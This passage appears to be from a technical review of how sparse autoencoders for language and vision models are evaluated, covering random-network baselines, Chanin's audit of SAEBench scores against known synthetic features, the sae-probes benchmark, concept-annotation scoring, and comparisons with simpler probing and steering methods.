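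Two further results weaken this objection. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a tilt of only 18 degrees, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. They also found that an ordinary SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training steps, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. They suggest that SAEs may achieve most of their reconstruction by making small adjustments to random directions. If so, the Soft-Frozen Decoder resembles an ordinary SAE early in training, and its good scores could mean either that small adjustments capture something real or that an SAE can score well without real features.

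The trained SAEs also had a larger advantage than the summary suggests. Across three models and layers, they were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Outside the middle layer of Gemma, the editing comparisons are not very informative, because every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5.

### SAEs trained on random networks

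One can also train an ordinary SAE on a randomised language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies in which they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. To score a feature's description, they marked words in several passages and asked a language model to judge, from the description, which passages had the marks where the feature would fire.

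The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance in a control where each word received a new random vector every time it occurred, so an above-chance score requires some consistent structure. The test is less sensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the Pythia model with a billion parameters, SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active features reconstructed activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores.

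Many features from random models fired on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, while features from random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different words and still matched their descriptions well.

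Heap and colleagues point out that the simple features may be real. Suppose an input is the sum of two directions with strengths a and b, and a random layer multiplies it by a matrix W:

W(a d₁ + b d₂) = a (W d₁) + b (W d₂)

The result is still a sum of two directions with the same strengths. A random network could therefore pass on the sparse structure of language, and an SAE that recovered that structure would describe the network correctly. In small experiments, random layers also seemed to add sparse structure to data that had none. Heap and colleagues leave open which process explains their results. Either way, a feature's description can be accurate even if the network learned nothing, so a high score can't show that training produced the feature.

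Results may differ in other domains. Heap and colleagues describe an earlier study of chess, which found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare, whereas many concepts in language are.

### An audit of the scores

Random baselines show whether a score can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but researchers who design SAEs usually need to compare two trained ones. Chanin tested whether the scores are good enough for that by checking whether they stay the same when rerun, whether they improve and separate SAEs during training, and whether they agree with known features.

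For the first test, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Sparse probing scores with one feature varied enough that a difference of less than 0.035 between two single runs could be noise. The gap between the Frozen Decoder and the trained SAE was only 0.03. It was averaged over three seeds, but the trained SAE's scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 across them. A close match between a random and a trained SAE can therefore partly reflect the benchmark's imprecision. RAVEL looked stable, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but its cause and isolation scores varied by 0.019 and 0.018. Reruns that did better on one did worse on the other by almost the same amount.

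The second test followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 features zeroed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on. With the standard ten zeroed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs. TPP rose for all four with ten or fewer features zeroed and fell for all four with 50 or more.

The measured decline begins after the first 100 million tokens, and the entirely random SAE scored about zero with ten features, so the decline does not have the absurd implication Chanin draws from it, that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. These SAEs may also really have gotten worse in some respects. They had 50 or 100 active features per token, well below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate for a middle layer of the same model, and having too few can lead training away from the correct dictionary. The test with known features is better evidence because it does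 not assume that training helps.

### SynthSAEBench and known features

SynthSAEBench generates artificial activations from 16,384 features with known directions. Most of the features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only when its parent is active and its siblings are not. Some features are much more common than others. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, each with 4,096 dictionary entries. To measure an SAE's true quality, Chanin paired its entries with the known directions and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

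Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could test only the other scores this way. The table shows each tested score's rank correlation with true quality, for features common enough that an SAE of this size should have learned them.

| Score (number of features used) | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
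| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With ten features, SCR gave a perfect SAE, one with the correct directions and strengths, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though it otherwise looks reasonable at that setting. With 500 features, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. TPP scores were unrelated to SAE quality at the standard setting of ten features. They agreed better with quality when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn (0.42 with ten features), so TPP may be measuring how features mix. Chanin recommends using neither score.

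Sparse probing did best, but its accuracy reaches a ceiling. With 16 features, it exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also agreed less well with a second measure of quality, how reliably an entry fires when its feature is present and not otherwise. Its correlation with this measure was 0.31 with one feature and −0.22 with 16.

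*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ran a simpler test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones. A benchmark built on familiar concepts could miss this failure if those concepts are the common ones.

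### The score that held up best

The most reliable score in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes. It uses 113 classification tasks instead of five, and it uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise each probe. When probes are limited to one feature, a difference of 0.004 between two single runs is enough to be meaningful. Sae-probes also separated clearly different SAE designs better than any other score that does not measure reconstruction.

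The benchmark had more trouble telling similar autoencoders apart. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants reliably: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five features, and RAVEL. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily have reported an improvement that came from the seed.

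Despite its advantages, sae-probes provides limited evidence about features. It depends only on the encoder, so shuffling the decoder directions did not change its score. An entirely random SAE scored 0.745, against 0.881 for the trained one. The gap is clear, but a reader who saw only the random SAE's score might take it for a decent result.

### Matching features to human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features from SAEs for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with existing human labels for images. For each label, such as a bird's striped belly, it searches for the feature that fires on the set of images most similar to the labelled set, or for a group of up to three features that together cover the label. The score is F₁, which is high only if the features fire on most of the labelled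 images and few others.

Selection and scoring use the same labels here, so the search itself guarantees some of the score. A larger dictionary offers more opportunities for a chance match, and untrained SAEs did score higher as their dictionaries grew. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same search when they compare dictionary sizes.

They also made a test that the search had not used. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After filtering out bad edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. The score checks whether the matched features respond:

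score = average change in firing for the added attribute − average change for the removed one

If the features for "spotted" switch on in a net 35% of pairs and those for "solid" switch off in a net 30%, the score is 0.35 − (−0.30), or 0.65.

Both scores separated trained SAEs from an untrained one and from random activations, and the score for edited images dropped to nearly zero in both controls. Some established scores failed this check. A score for the similarity of a feature's images hardly changed, and a score for whether the SAE preserves which images are neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE. However, a fully untrained SAE is an easy test. All the scores in Chanin's table also fell when the SAE was entirely random, and the partly random SAEs were the ones that were hard to tell from trained ones. Klotz and colleagues did not test partly random SAEs.

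The edited images exposed a problem that matching alone would have missed. For one SAE design on the bird images, matching scores kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had found features that coincided with the labels but didn't respond to the attributes themselves. On the scenes, the two scores were nearly unrelated across SAEs when groups of features were allowed, and negatively related for single features.

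### Doing a job better than a simple method

Someone who wants an SAE for a particular job can compare it with a simpler method. Chanin summarises three such comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, including when training examples were scarce or mislabelled. When Wu and colleagues tried to steer a model's output towards a concept, SAE features worked less well than either writing a prompt or using the average difference between activations with and without the concept. Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety-related probing task.

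Karvonen and colleagues likewise acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. Their SAEs did beat probes restricted to the same number of raw activation values, but this is a weak baseline, since a probe that can use all the values is much harder to beat. On the annotated images, probes using all the values did better than every SAE that Klotz and colleagues tested.

An SAE is less likely to win these comparisons merely because of how the test is designed, since the simple method faces the same task and test data. But they don't settle whether the features are real. Logistic regression has labels and can use the whole activation, while an SAE has to find its features without labels, so it could lose and still have found features that the model uses. The tasks also start with a concept that someone has already named, so they can't test whether an SAE would reveal one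 that nobody had thought to look for. Even so, researchers who claim that an SAE is useful for a task should test a partly random SAE on the same task, which would show how much of the success depends on the features the SAE learned.
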